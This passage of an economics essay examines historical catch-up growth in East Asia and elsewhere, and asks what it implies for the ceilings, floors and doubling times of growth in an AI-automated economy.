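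Abramovitz found a much stronger tendency to catch up among 16 countries. Their ranking by output per hour in 1870 was almost exactly the reverse of their ranking by growth over the next 109 years, with a rank correlation of −0.97. But all 16 were industrialised by the time he chose them, so his list leaves out countries that started poor and stayed poor. It also leaves out Argentina, which, according to Pritchett and Summers, had about the same income per person as France or Germany in 1890 and later fell behind.

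### How long fast growth lasts

Pritchett and Summers used data up to 2010 to date the periods in which each country's growth changed sharply. These are the fastest periods of four countries that industrialised with borrowed technology:

| Country | Period | Growth in income per person, per year | Growth in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1959–1970 | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| Taiwan | 1962–1994 | 6.8% | 3.5% |
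| South Korea | 1962–1982 | 6.3% | 8.4% |
| South Korea | 1982–1991 | 8.4% | 4.4% |
| China | 1977–1991 | 7.6% | 8.6% |
| China | 1991–2010 | 8.6% | data end |

The average Korean in 1990 was at least 638 percent richer than his parents had been in 1960, while the average person outside Asia was 72 percent richer (Sarel 1995, *Growth in East Asia*).

Taiwan's record resembles the worked example. If the frontier grows at 2 percent a year, 32 years of growth at 6.8 percent would multiply a country's income relative to the frontier by about 4.3, compared with about 4.1 in the example over the same period. A β of 3 percent therefore describes one of the most successful copiers, not a typical poor country.

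Few countries have kept up such growth for long. Pritchett and Summers found 28 periods, in 25 countries, of growth above 6 percent a year. The median length was nine years, though their method couldn't detect periods shorter than eight. After the booms ended, the median growth rate was 2.1 percent, about the world average. Some of these booms had little to do with copying, since Gabon and Angola export oil and Sierra Leone was emerging from a civil war.

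Brazil's income per person grew by 5.2 percent a year from 1967 to 1980, and then hardly at all for 22 years. The country was still well behind the frontier when growth stalled, so it hadn't run out of technology to copy.

In the formula, growth slows gradually as the technology gap closes. But countries' growth rates in one decade accounted for only 6 to 13 percent of the differences in their growth rates in the next. A poor country's technology gap lasts for decades, so the gap alone can't explain why growth suddenly starts or stops.

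Fast-growing countries tend to slow down. One of Pritchett and Summers's regressions predicted that China's income per person would grow by 5.0 percent a year from 2013 to 2023, down from 9.7 percent in the 2000s. According to China's official figures, which many economists distrust, it grew by 5 to 6 percent a year.

Most poor countries never had a long boom. India's income per person grew by 2.1 percent a year from 1950 to 1993, roughly the world average, so India did little catching up. Average income in the West (here including Japan) was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, according to Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017). Even in East Asia, eight of the 23 economies accounted for most of the region's exceptional growth from 1965 to 1990, according to Page's *The East Asian Miracle*.

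### Where the growth came from

Economists use *growth accounting* to divide an economy's growth among its sources. They multiply the growth of capital (machines and buildings) by capital's share of income, do the same for labour, and subtract both from the economy's growth. The remainder is growth in total factor productivity. Better technology raises productivity, but so do better management and moving resources to where they are more useful.

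Young (1994), in *The Tyranny of Numbers*, did this for four East Asian economies. In South Korea outside farming, capital grew by 13.7 percent a year from 1966 to 1990 and received 32 percent of income, so it contributed 13.7 × 0.32 = 4.4 percentage points of growth. Young counted educated and experienced workers as more labour than others, in line with their pay. His figures give these contributions:

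| Economy | Output growth per year | From capital | From labour | From productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1966–91 | 7.3% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Singapore, 1966–90 | 8.5% | 6.1 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| South Korea (non-farm), 1966–90 | 10.4% | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Taiwan (non-farm), 1966–90 | 9.6% | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

Their output had grown at an almost unprecedented rate, but their productivity had not. Young says that other economies in the developed world and Latin America had matched their productivity growth over equally long periods. The journal version, Young's *The tyranny of numbers* (1995), also gives increases in capital and labour the fundamental role in their growth.

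The result for Singapore is the hardest to believe. Young reports that its government gave him unpublished data but disagreed with all of his conclusions. In a table reproduced in *Economic Growth in East Asia*, the economists Kim and Lau instead attributed 23 percent of Singapore's growth of 8.9 percent a year, or about two percentage points, to technical progress.

In 2002 Chang-Tai Hsieh pointed out that if Singapore had kept adding capital without becoming more productive, the return on capital should have fallen steeply. He found that it hadn't, and concluded that its productivity had grown much faster than Young thought. His results for South Korea and Hong Kong were close to Young's, so the dispute over Singapore doesn't overturn the broader finding.

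Kim and Lau's percentages can also make South Korea look technologically stagnant, because they are shares of very different growth rates. In their table, technical progress accounts for 14 percent of South Korea's growth and 49 percent of America's. South Korea grew by 8.6 percent a year and America by 3.1 percent, so technical progress added similar amounts, 1.2 points a year in South Korea and 1.5 in America. South Korea grew faster because it added far more capital and labour. In Japan, technical progress added 3.1 points a year, about twice as much as in America.

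A deeper objection is that technology also leads to investment because, as Abramovitz notes, the chance to modernise is a reason to invest. We can roughly allow for this by crediting technology with the investment needed to keep capital growing in step with the output that technology adds. In South Korea, that raises productivity's contribution from 1.6 points to about 2.4 (1.6 ÷ 0.68), which is still less than a quarter of the growth.

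The allowance doesn't cover the knowledge built into machines. When a Korean firm bought a foreign machine, growth accounting counted the purchase as capital, even though the machine's design drew on decades of other people's experiments. If the purchase price reflected the machine's quality, using it well might add nothing to measured productivity. A country can therefore copy a great deal while its measured productivity grows slowly.

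### How long technologies took to arrive

Comin and Mestieri measured the spread of technologies directly, using a method that Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn had published in 2010. Graphs of how much a country uses a technology, such as telephone lines, rise steeply and then bend in much the same way everywhere. A curve lies further to the right if the country started later, and lower if it uses the technology less.

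The data cover 25 technologies and 139 countries, and about two-thirds of the estimates were plausible and precise enough to use. On average, a technology reached a country 42 years after its invention.

| Technology | Invented | Average lag | Typical use, relative to the West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Steel | 1855 | 68 years | 69% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
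| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

Newer technologies have reached poor countries much sooner after their invention than older ones did, but the gap between rich and poor countries in how much people use them has widened. When Comin and Mestieri put both trends into a model of economic growth, it reproduced about three-quarters of the increase in the income gap between the West and the rest of the world since 1820. Late arrival explained a significant part of the divergence in the nineteenth century, while lower use in poor countries was the main cause in the twentieth.

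These lags are a poor guide to how long reproduction takes. A country might wait decades for a technology because it had no money, roads or customers for it. It can also use a technology without being able to make it. The personal computer reached Vietnam in 11 years, according to *Robots and Economic Development*, a Center for Global Development post by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, but Vietnam could import computers without knowing how to make a processor.

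### What set the pace

Much of East Asia's growth came from changes a country can make only once. In Singapore, the share of people with jobs rose from 27 percent in 1966 to 51 percent in 1990. Young attributes 2.6 percentage points of the 6.6 percent annual growth in output per person to this rise. Singapore also raised investment from 11 percent of its output in 1960 to 47 percent in 1984. South Korea's investment rate rose from about 5 percent in the early 1950s to nearly 40 percent in 1991.

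Moving people from farms to factories and offices also helped, because they usually produced more there. Leaving farming out of the calculation lowers the annual growth of output per worker by 0.6 percentage points in Taiwan and 0.7 in South Korea.

About 27 percent of South Korean workers had been to secondary school in 1966, and 75 percent had by 1990. In each of the four economies, better education added about 1 percent a year to the effective amount of labour. Weighted by labour's share of income, this added between 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. The estimate values schooling by the higher wages it brings, so it leaves out any help that educated workers gave their firms in adopting new technology. Soviet experts taught basic mathematics in Chinese steel plants, which suggests that this help could be important.

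Growth accounting does not measure the contribution of exports separately. Foreign sales let factories grow beyond the home market and paid for imported machines, so they probably raised both investment and productivity. In Amsden's account, South Korea's government also tied subsidies to performance, including export targets, which put pressure on firms to master the technology they had borrowed. Young's figures do not show how large these effects were.

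It is equally hard to tell how much institutions matter, but in some cases they have held back technologies that people already understood. Frey argues that the main obstacle to development is the politics of new technology, not the technology itself. In nineteenth-century China, boat owners and officials who profited from shipping rice by canal fought the railways. By 1898, Switzerland had more kilometres of railway than China.

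Cotton mills are another example, studied by the economic historian Gregory Clark. The machines weren't especially complicated, and most jobs required little skill. Yet in 1910 one English worker tended more machines than two Mexican workers, or four Japanese, Indian or Chinese ones. Low wages explain some of this, since they gave mill owners less reason to economise on labour. But Frey also describes how Mexican unions won an agreement fixing the number of machines per worker, and how Indian workers refused to run more. Japanese mills overcame this resistance, and by the 1930s Japan was the world's leading textile exporter.

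China's growth also sped up without any sudden change in the technology available to copy. It rose from 4.3 percent a year between 1968 and 1977 to 7.6 percent over the next 14 years, as the government allowed more private business and opened the country to foreign trade. China was already far behind the frontier before these reforms. But the reforms also let in foreign companies, with their equipment and engineers, so it's hard to separate the effect of better institutions from the effect of new knowledge.

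Mastering a technique took time even where conditions were good. Hyundai began assembling Ford cars in South Korea in 1968 but didn't release an engine of its own design until 1991. This 23-year gap overstates the time needed for copying, because a company can make a licensed engine long before it can design one. But it does show that a firm may spend decades acquiring the knowledge behind a product it already makes.

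### How much was a shortage of technical knowledge

None of the studies cited here isolates the effect of missing technical knowledge. The best evidence that it mattered comes from Japan's translated technical books and the Soviet teachers in Chinese steel plants.

Other evidence suggests that a lack of know-how was seldom the main obstacle. If a country already has some telephones or modern looms, somebody there knows how to run them, so a lack of basic know-how is unlikely to be the only reason it doesn't have more. Comin and Mestieri attribute most of the twentieth-century divergence in income to this limited use of technologies that countries already had. They leave open why use was limited, and a shortage of skilled people could be part of the reason.

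Growth accounting estimates how much each input contributed to growth, but it doesn't show which input was the bottleneck. Suppose a country buys a steel mill for $100 million, and it stands idle until an engineer who costs $100,000 shows the crew how to run it. Growth accounting would attribute almost all of the new steel to the mill, although the missing knowledge determined when production began. But many countries that stayed poor could have paid for such engineers, which suggests that something else usually held them back.

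## What catch-up growth implies for AI

The countries that were most successful at copying existing technologies grew by about 10 percent a year. Some people treat that rate as an upper limit for AI copying the same technologies, because those countries had blueprints and still grew no faster. Others treat it as a minimum, because those countries depended on workers who took decades to raise and train, and AI doesn't.

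Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls growth in world output "explosive" if it exceeds 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, the world economy would double in less than three years, compared with about seven years at 10 percent and 23 years at 3 percent.

### Whether 10 percent is a ceiling

Written out in full, the ceiling argument goes like this:

1. Poor countries could copy technologies that others had already made work.
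2. Even the most successful grew by only about 10 percent a year.
3. So something other than a lack of designs limited them.
4. The same thing will limit AI.

The 10 percent figure is for whole economies over a decade or more, and growth has been faster over shorter periods and in single sectors. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) mentions one-time growth of about 15 percent in China. According to the forum post *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, China's electricity production grew by about 14 percent a year from 2004 to 2007. So 10 percent isn't a physical maximum, but no country has sustained growth near 30 percent.

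Davidson lists this as an objection to his own scenario. However, someone in 1700 who treated the fastest growth on record as a ceiling would have been wrong. On Davidson's figures, which are very rough for early periods, growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, and then a few hundred years to reach 3 percent.

What catch-up growth implies for AI depends on what held those countries back. Matt Clancy, the economist on the sceptical side of the Asterisk debate, expects "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops take time to grow, builders need permits, and many jobs have produced no data that a machine could learn from. An AI with a robot body might have to learn such a job at the pace of a human apprentice, because the work doesn't generate data any faster. Clancy doesn't think any single bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, but he thinks they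 would add up. He gives explosive growth a 10 to 20 percent chance if AI can do most or all human work, while his opponent, Tamay Besiroglu, gives it 65 percent.

The time it takes to learn through hands-on practice limits how quickly AI can get the first plant of a kind working, but matters much less for the hundredth, which can run a copy of the AI that has already learned.

Political obstacles are harder for AI to remove. Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), finds it hard to imagine present institutions surviving even a fraction of the pace that Erdil and Besiroglu describe. The researcher Carl Shulman, interviewed in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, argues that a few willing governments would be enough. He cites the United Arab Emirates, which built up Dubai and Abu Dhabi by making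 it easy to do business there. Others might follow once they saw the profits or feared falling behind militarily.

A small country would find this difficult alone, since it would have to import ore, machines and chips from countries that might refuse to sell them. Export controls have kept ASML's best machines out of China, a far bigger customer than a small country would be. A large country with most of the supply chain at home could more plausibly do it.

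Hammond also argues that China's record is a poor guide to rich economies because it was "growth from a much lower base". He says a person can survive a car going from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but going from 60 to 600 in the same time could be deadly. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because a car has the same engine at 60 miles an hour as at rest, while an economy ten times as large has roughly ten times as many factories to build new ones with. The low base mattered mainly because China could replace very old methods with much better ones from abroad.

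The ceiling argument therefore works only if politics or some other obstacle limits an AI economy as much as it limited the copying countries. That could happen, but those countries' growth rates alone don't show that it will.

### Whether 10 percent is a floor

The opposite argument also starts from the growth record:

1. Some countries grew by about 10 percent a year with workers they had to raise and educate.
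2. AI removes that delay, because its owners can copy a trained model.
3. An AI economy would have everything else that made such growth possible.
4. So it would grow by at least 10 percent a year.

Davidson's report gives the best reason to think faster training matters. He argues that until about 1880, more output allowed the population to grow, and more people produced more ideas and more output. Then families began having fewer children as they became richer, and growth stopped accelerating. With AI, people could again turn output into workers, this time by buying computers and robots.

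In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, an economy grows quickly without new technology by spending its savings on AI workers and ordinary capital. They estimate that the computing hardware to replace one worker costs about $15,000. At that price, the economy grows by more than 30 percent a year if people save at least a fifth of their income, a smaller share than several East Asian countries have saved.

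The $15,000 is based on an uncertain estimate of how much computing a human brain does. Erdil and Besiroglu say that if the true amount is ten times as high, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. The $15,000 also excludes the cost of the robots' bodies.

They use China as a precedent, not as a guaranteed minimum. Growth has already reached 15 percent, so reaching 30 percent only requires doubling that rate, with AI able to help with the building. They think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

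Slow training was only part of what held poor countries back, which weakens the floor argument. Hammond points out that when people move from poor countries to the United States, their wages immediately close more than 40 percent of the gap with American-born workers. Those who move may be unusually capable, but moving doesn't give them a new education. They earn more largely because they work with better equipment, in better-run firms and under different institutions. An AI without those things might be no more productive than a well-trained engineer without them.

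A second problem is that the copying countries had some advantages that an AI economy would lack. They bought machines from richer countries and sold goods to them. One country that automated early could still do this, but the world as a whole has no richer trading partner. The copying countries could also move farmers into other work, which a rich economy has mostly done already. Robots could more than replace that source of new labour if they can do nearly every job.

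If they can't, automation might produce a large gain that arrives slowly. Erdil and Besiroglu's review includes a formula for this case, which can be written as:

increase in output = (1 ÷ f)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here f is the share of tasks that still need people, and σ (sigma) measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. In this case σ is below 1. The formula assumes that AI makes the automated tasks practically free. If σ is zero, every task is indispensable, so automating half of them only doubles output, as the people who used to do them move to the other half.

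If people still have to do a quarter of the tasks and σ is a third, output rises eightfold. Spread over 40 years, that rise adds about 5.3 percentage points a year to ordinary growth, so the total could well stay below 10 percent. The floor argument therefore holds only if AI takes over almost all work fairly quickly, including much of the hands-on tuning of factories.

### The limit set by building

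Both arguments run together two things that a copier needs, the knowledge of how to make something and the machines to make it with. A simple formula separates them:

capital growth = share of output reinvested × (output ÷ capital) − depreciation

Depreciation is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose an economy reinvests 40 percent of its output, has capital worth three years of output, and has depreciation of 5 percent. Its capital grows by 0.4 × 1/3 − 0.05, or about 8 percent a year.

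That is close to what the best copiers achieved, and some of them did reinvest about 40 percent. It also shows why perfect knowledge wouldn't have made their growth unlimited. Even if managers knew exactly how to build and run every plant, the economy would still have to make the steel, concrete and machinery first.

Forethought gives figures for American manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital. (Its page prints billions, but it must mean trillions, because the whole US economy produced about $26 trillion that year and manufacturing accounts for about a tenth of it. The ratio of about 2.1 is the same either way.) With the same 5 percent depreciation, the formula gives very different results depending on how much people reinvest:

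| Example | Share reinvested | Capital ÷ yearly output | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing copier | 40% | 3 | 8% | 9 years |
| US manufacturing ratio | 100% | 2.1 | 43% | 2 years |
| US manufacturing ratio | 20% | 2.1 | 4.5% | 16 years |

No real economy reinvests everything it produces, because people need some of the output to live on. An automated economy could reinvest a larger share than South Korea did, because robots don't need food or housing. But its owners and governments would have to choose to do so.

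Under the same formula, an economy of human workers that keeps adding machines eventually runs out of people to operate them, so each new machine adds less output and growth slows. If every new machine comes with an AI to run it, output can keep pace with capital.

Know-how affects growth through the ratio of output to capital. If an AI builds plants at the normal cost but runs them so badly that they produce half as much as they should, growth with everything reinvested falls from 43 percent to about 19 percent. With 20 percent reinvested, growth falls to slightly below zero because new investment no longer covers the wear on existing plants. The Chinese steel plants that received Soviet machines without training had a similar problem.

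### How fast known machines could multiply

Forethought used two methods to estimate that robots could double in about a year with today's physical technology.

One Forethought estimate starts from manufacturing, where $5.4 trillion of capital produces $2.6 trillion of value a year. At that rate, the capital takes about two years to produce its own worth, which gives its doubling time. Forethought notes that this ignores the time it takes to build factories and the cost of human labour, which it puts very roughly at half the cost of producing capital. It expects the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh the labour cost. It also assumes that superhuman management might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

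So the one-year figure assumes that the AI goes beyond copying and gets at least twice as much out of today's machines. That may be possible in a badly run workshop, but a chip plant that already runs around the clock has less room to improve. The calculation also counts only manufacturing capital, although factories depend on mines, power stations and railways.

Forethought's other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory, because that cost is normally spread over years of production. If the number of robots has to double within months, somebody must pay for new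 factories almost at once and rush to build them. Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, then shortens it to about one because AI would replace the human planners and engineers.

Forethought rightly puts less weight on this method. The robot's work is worth $240,000 only at today's wages, and wages for that work would fall as robots multiplied.

Forethought also gives inconsistent estimates of how long a doubling might take, with "on the order of a year" in its main text and "on the order of a few years" at the end of its appendix. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years, but each of those industries could draw materials and workers from a much larger economy that was growing slowly, which isn't possible when everything in the economy is doubling.

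Binder's method deals with several of these problems because it follows the whole supply chain. Making machinery takes steel, making steel takes ore and electricity, and a power station takes machinery. From US data on nearly 400 industries, he calculates the fastest rate at which all of them could expand together. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* then adds one cost after another. These are the results if every plant runs around the clock, apart from maintenance and similar stops:

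| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Machines and materials, with free labour | 10 months |
| Also the cost of robots and computing | 11 months |
| Also more expensive mining and energy | 12 months |
| Also delays in building and delivery | 14 months |
| Also consumption | 26 months |

Consumption makes the largest difference and is also the hardest to predict. Binder thinks competition would push people to reinvest more. If two countries start equal and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will produce about twice as much after two years.

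*Part 1* also allows a rough test of how much slow tuning would matter. Before Binder adds consumption and the higher costs of mining and energy, the economy doubles in about 13 months if delays average about five weeks for equipment and six months for buildings, and in about 18 months if they average six months and two years. A long start-up at every plant would therefore slow the expansion noticeably but not come close to stopping it. The calculation assumes that every plant eventually works properly, which a copier with incomplete know-how can't take for granted.

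These speeds apply to an economy that has already reorganised to grow. Machinery makes up about 1 percent of current US output, but 17 percent of output in the fastest-growing version. Binder estimates that this shift would take several years, so the first doubling would be slower than later ones.

All this gives a limit on how fast an economy could grow, not a forecast of how fast it will. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder partly agrees, since he calls his rate a maximum and says that whether AI will automate all work is a question about technology, not economics.

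### When the estimates assume better technology

Shulman expects an automated economy to double every few months, considerably faster than catch-up growth. He bases this on how quickly investments would pay for themselves, starting with chips. An H100 costs about $30,000 and, he thinks, performs roughly as much computation as a human brain. A skilled worker paid $100 an hour earns $30,000 in 300 hours, so a chip that could do the same work around the clock would pay for itself in under two weeks.

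He concedes that rapid expansion would make chips more expensive. In 2022 TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. If its customers had to pay for a second set of plants within a year, on top of the usual $70 billion, its prices would have to rise to almost two and a half times their former level. Buyers could easily afford that at $100 an hour.

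A payback time of two weeks means that a new chip plant would be extremely profitable once it worked, not that the stock of chips could double in two weeks. People would still have to build the plant and tune it, and each batch of wafers would still take months.

Shulman explicitly assumes better technology for robots and solar panels. He says that an industrial robot costing $50,000 to $100,000 could replace several factory workers if it had good enough software. To get its payback time well below a year, he also assumes "vastly improved technology" and better management. The best solar panels already generate as much energy as it took to make them in less than a year, or about two-thirds of a year in a sunny desert. To reach a doubling time of about a month, he assumes roughly another tenfold improvement, like those of the past 70 years.

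Shulman's evidence that such speeds are possible comes from biology. Some cyanobacteria double in 12 hours, using only sunlight for energy. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that larger and more complicated organisms take longer. Shulman replied that this is partly because wild animals have to find their food, and that farmers have bred chickens that reach an enormous size in six weeks. People also spend years learning, which a copied AI doesn't have to do. These are fair points about what physics allows, but they don't show that anyone could build a factory that works like a bacterium, and nobody has yet.

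Energy could be a tighter limit for known technology. A reader of Forethought's note thought the minimum doubling time of a solar-powered automated factory might be significantly longer than the note estimated. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder finds that with today's solar panels, the electricity industry would take about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, longer than any other industry he lists. An economy running on these panels could double in about 17 months at best.

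He then designs a solar system meant to multiply quickly. His panels need to last only one year, so they can be very thin, without the heavy protection ordinary panels need to survive outdoors for 25 years. With storage and 1,000-kilometre power lines, the system takes about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build it.

The system could double in about seven days if the factories that make it required no energy. Including the factories' energy raises the doubling time to 13 days, and allowing for the time needed to process materials and build the plants raises it to 16.

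This would be first-time development, not reproduction. Binder allows for decades of engineering advances, and the design uses a type of solar cell that nobody mass-produces yet. The builders would have to learn how by trial and error.

The 16-day figure also applies only to energy. In a version of Binder's model that uses current technology and leaves out capital that only serves human workers, the whole economy doubles in about seven months. Making energy free reduces that only to about five and a half months, because machine tools and steel then limit growth. He says robots and chips may hold growth back more and are harder to reason about.

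### Where copying ends

Catch-up growth ends at the technological frontier. If AI helped every country get there, the world would gain a great deal, but only once.

In 2024, output per person was about $86,000 in the United States and about $24,000 in the world, adjusted for price differences. If every country reached the American level, world output would be about 3.6 times as large. The ratio is about six to one at market exchange rates, which overstate the gap because services such as haircuts cost much less in poor countries.

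A 3.6-fold increase would allow the world economy to grow by 10 percent a year for a little over 13 years, or by 30 percent a year for about five. Hammond argues more generally that the faster an economy grows, the sooner it reaches the new frontier, and he expects AI to bring a temporary burst of growth followed by a slower, steady pace.

Copying could raise productivity somewhat above the American average. Forethought estimates that the top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Other firms could presumably copy some of their methods, though not a good location or a famous brand.

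An economy of known machines could also pass the American level without inventing anything. Output per person is limited today partly because people have to do the work. If a haulage company with 100 trucks and 100 drivers buys another 100 trucks, the new ones stand idle. If each new truck comes with an AI that can drive it, the company can carry twice as much with trucks no better than its old ones. An economy that doubled its mines, mills and power stations in this way would double its output with the same population, and could then do so again.

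Catch-up growth is a poor guide to how far an automated economy could expand, mainly because a copying country's population limited its number of workers. Its income therefore depended on how much each worker could produce. In an automated economy, the number of workers can grow with the number of machines.

People might not want ten times as much of what they already have. Hammond gives the examples of a pizzeria whose customers eventually get sick of pizza and the comedian Jay Leno, who can't drive all his cars. Clancy adds that when one industry grows explosively, its products become cheap and make up little of total output. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that continuing to raise consumption per person would be considerably harder without new technology. But they note that in most countries, output would rise enormously if everyone had the standard of living that the richest residents already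 have with existing technology.

Natural resources would eventually limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that there is enough energy and land for the world economy to grow at least a hundredfold, even if it uses them no more efficiently. An economy that doubled every year would grow a hundredfold in less than seven years. Oil would run short much sooner. Binder calculates that building the capital for an economy four times as large would nearly exhaust oil reserves. The economy could switch to other known energy sources, but it would then grow more slowly. At the prices he expects in 2030, and before allowing for delays or consumption, he calculates that an economy would take about 17 months to double if powered by nuclear plants and about 18 if powered by solar panels and batteries, compared with 11 if it still had cheap fossil fuels.
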